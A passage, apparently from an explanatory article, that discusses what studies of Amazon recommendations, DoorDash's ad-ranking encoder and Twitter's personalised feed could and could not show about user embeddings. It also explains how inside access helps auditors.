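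Kozaczuk and colleagues could check their results against survey answers from Amazon customers, but they used vectors built for the study and didn't test whether having a baby or moving house changed anyone's recommendations. Zhao and colleagues worked with the encoder behind DoorDash's live ad ranker, but they removed inputs to test only one attribute, the category of a business, and tested no customer attributes this way.

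Inside access can also help auditors measure results. Huszár and colleagues used an experiment in which Twitter kept nearly two million randomly chosen accounts on a chronological feed, which an outsider couldn't have done. They reported in 2021 that the personalised feed amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. But the experiment compared whole feeds, so it can't show whether the difference came from user embeddings that encode politics, other parts of the ranking, or how people reacted to the posts.
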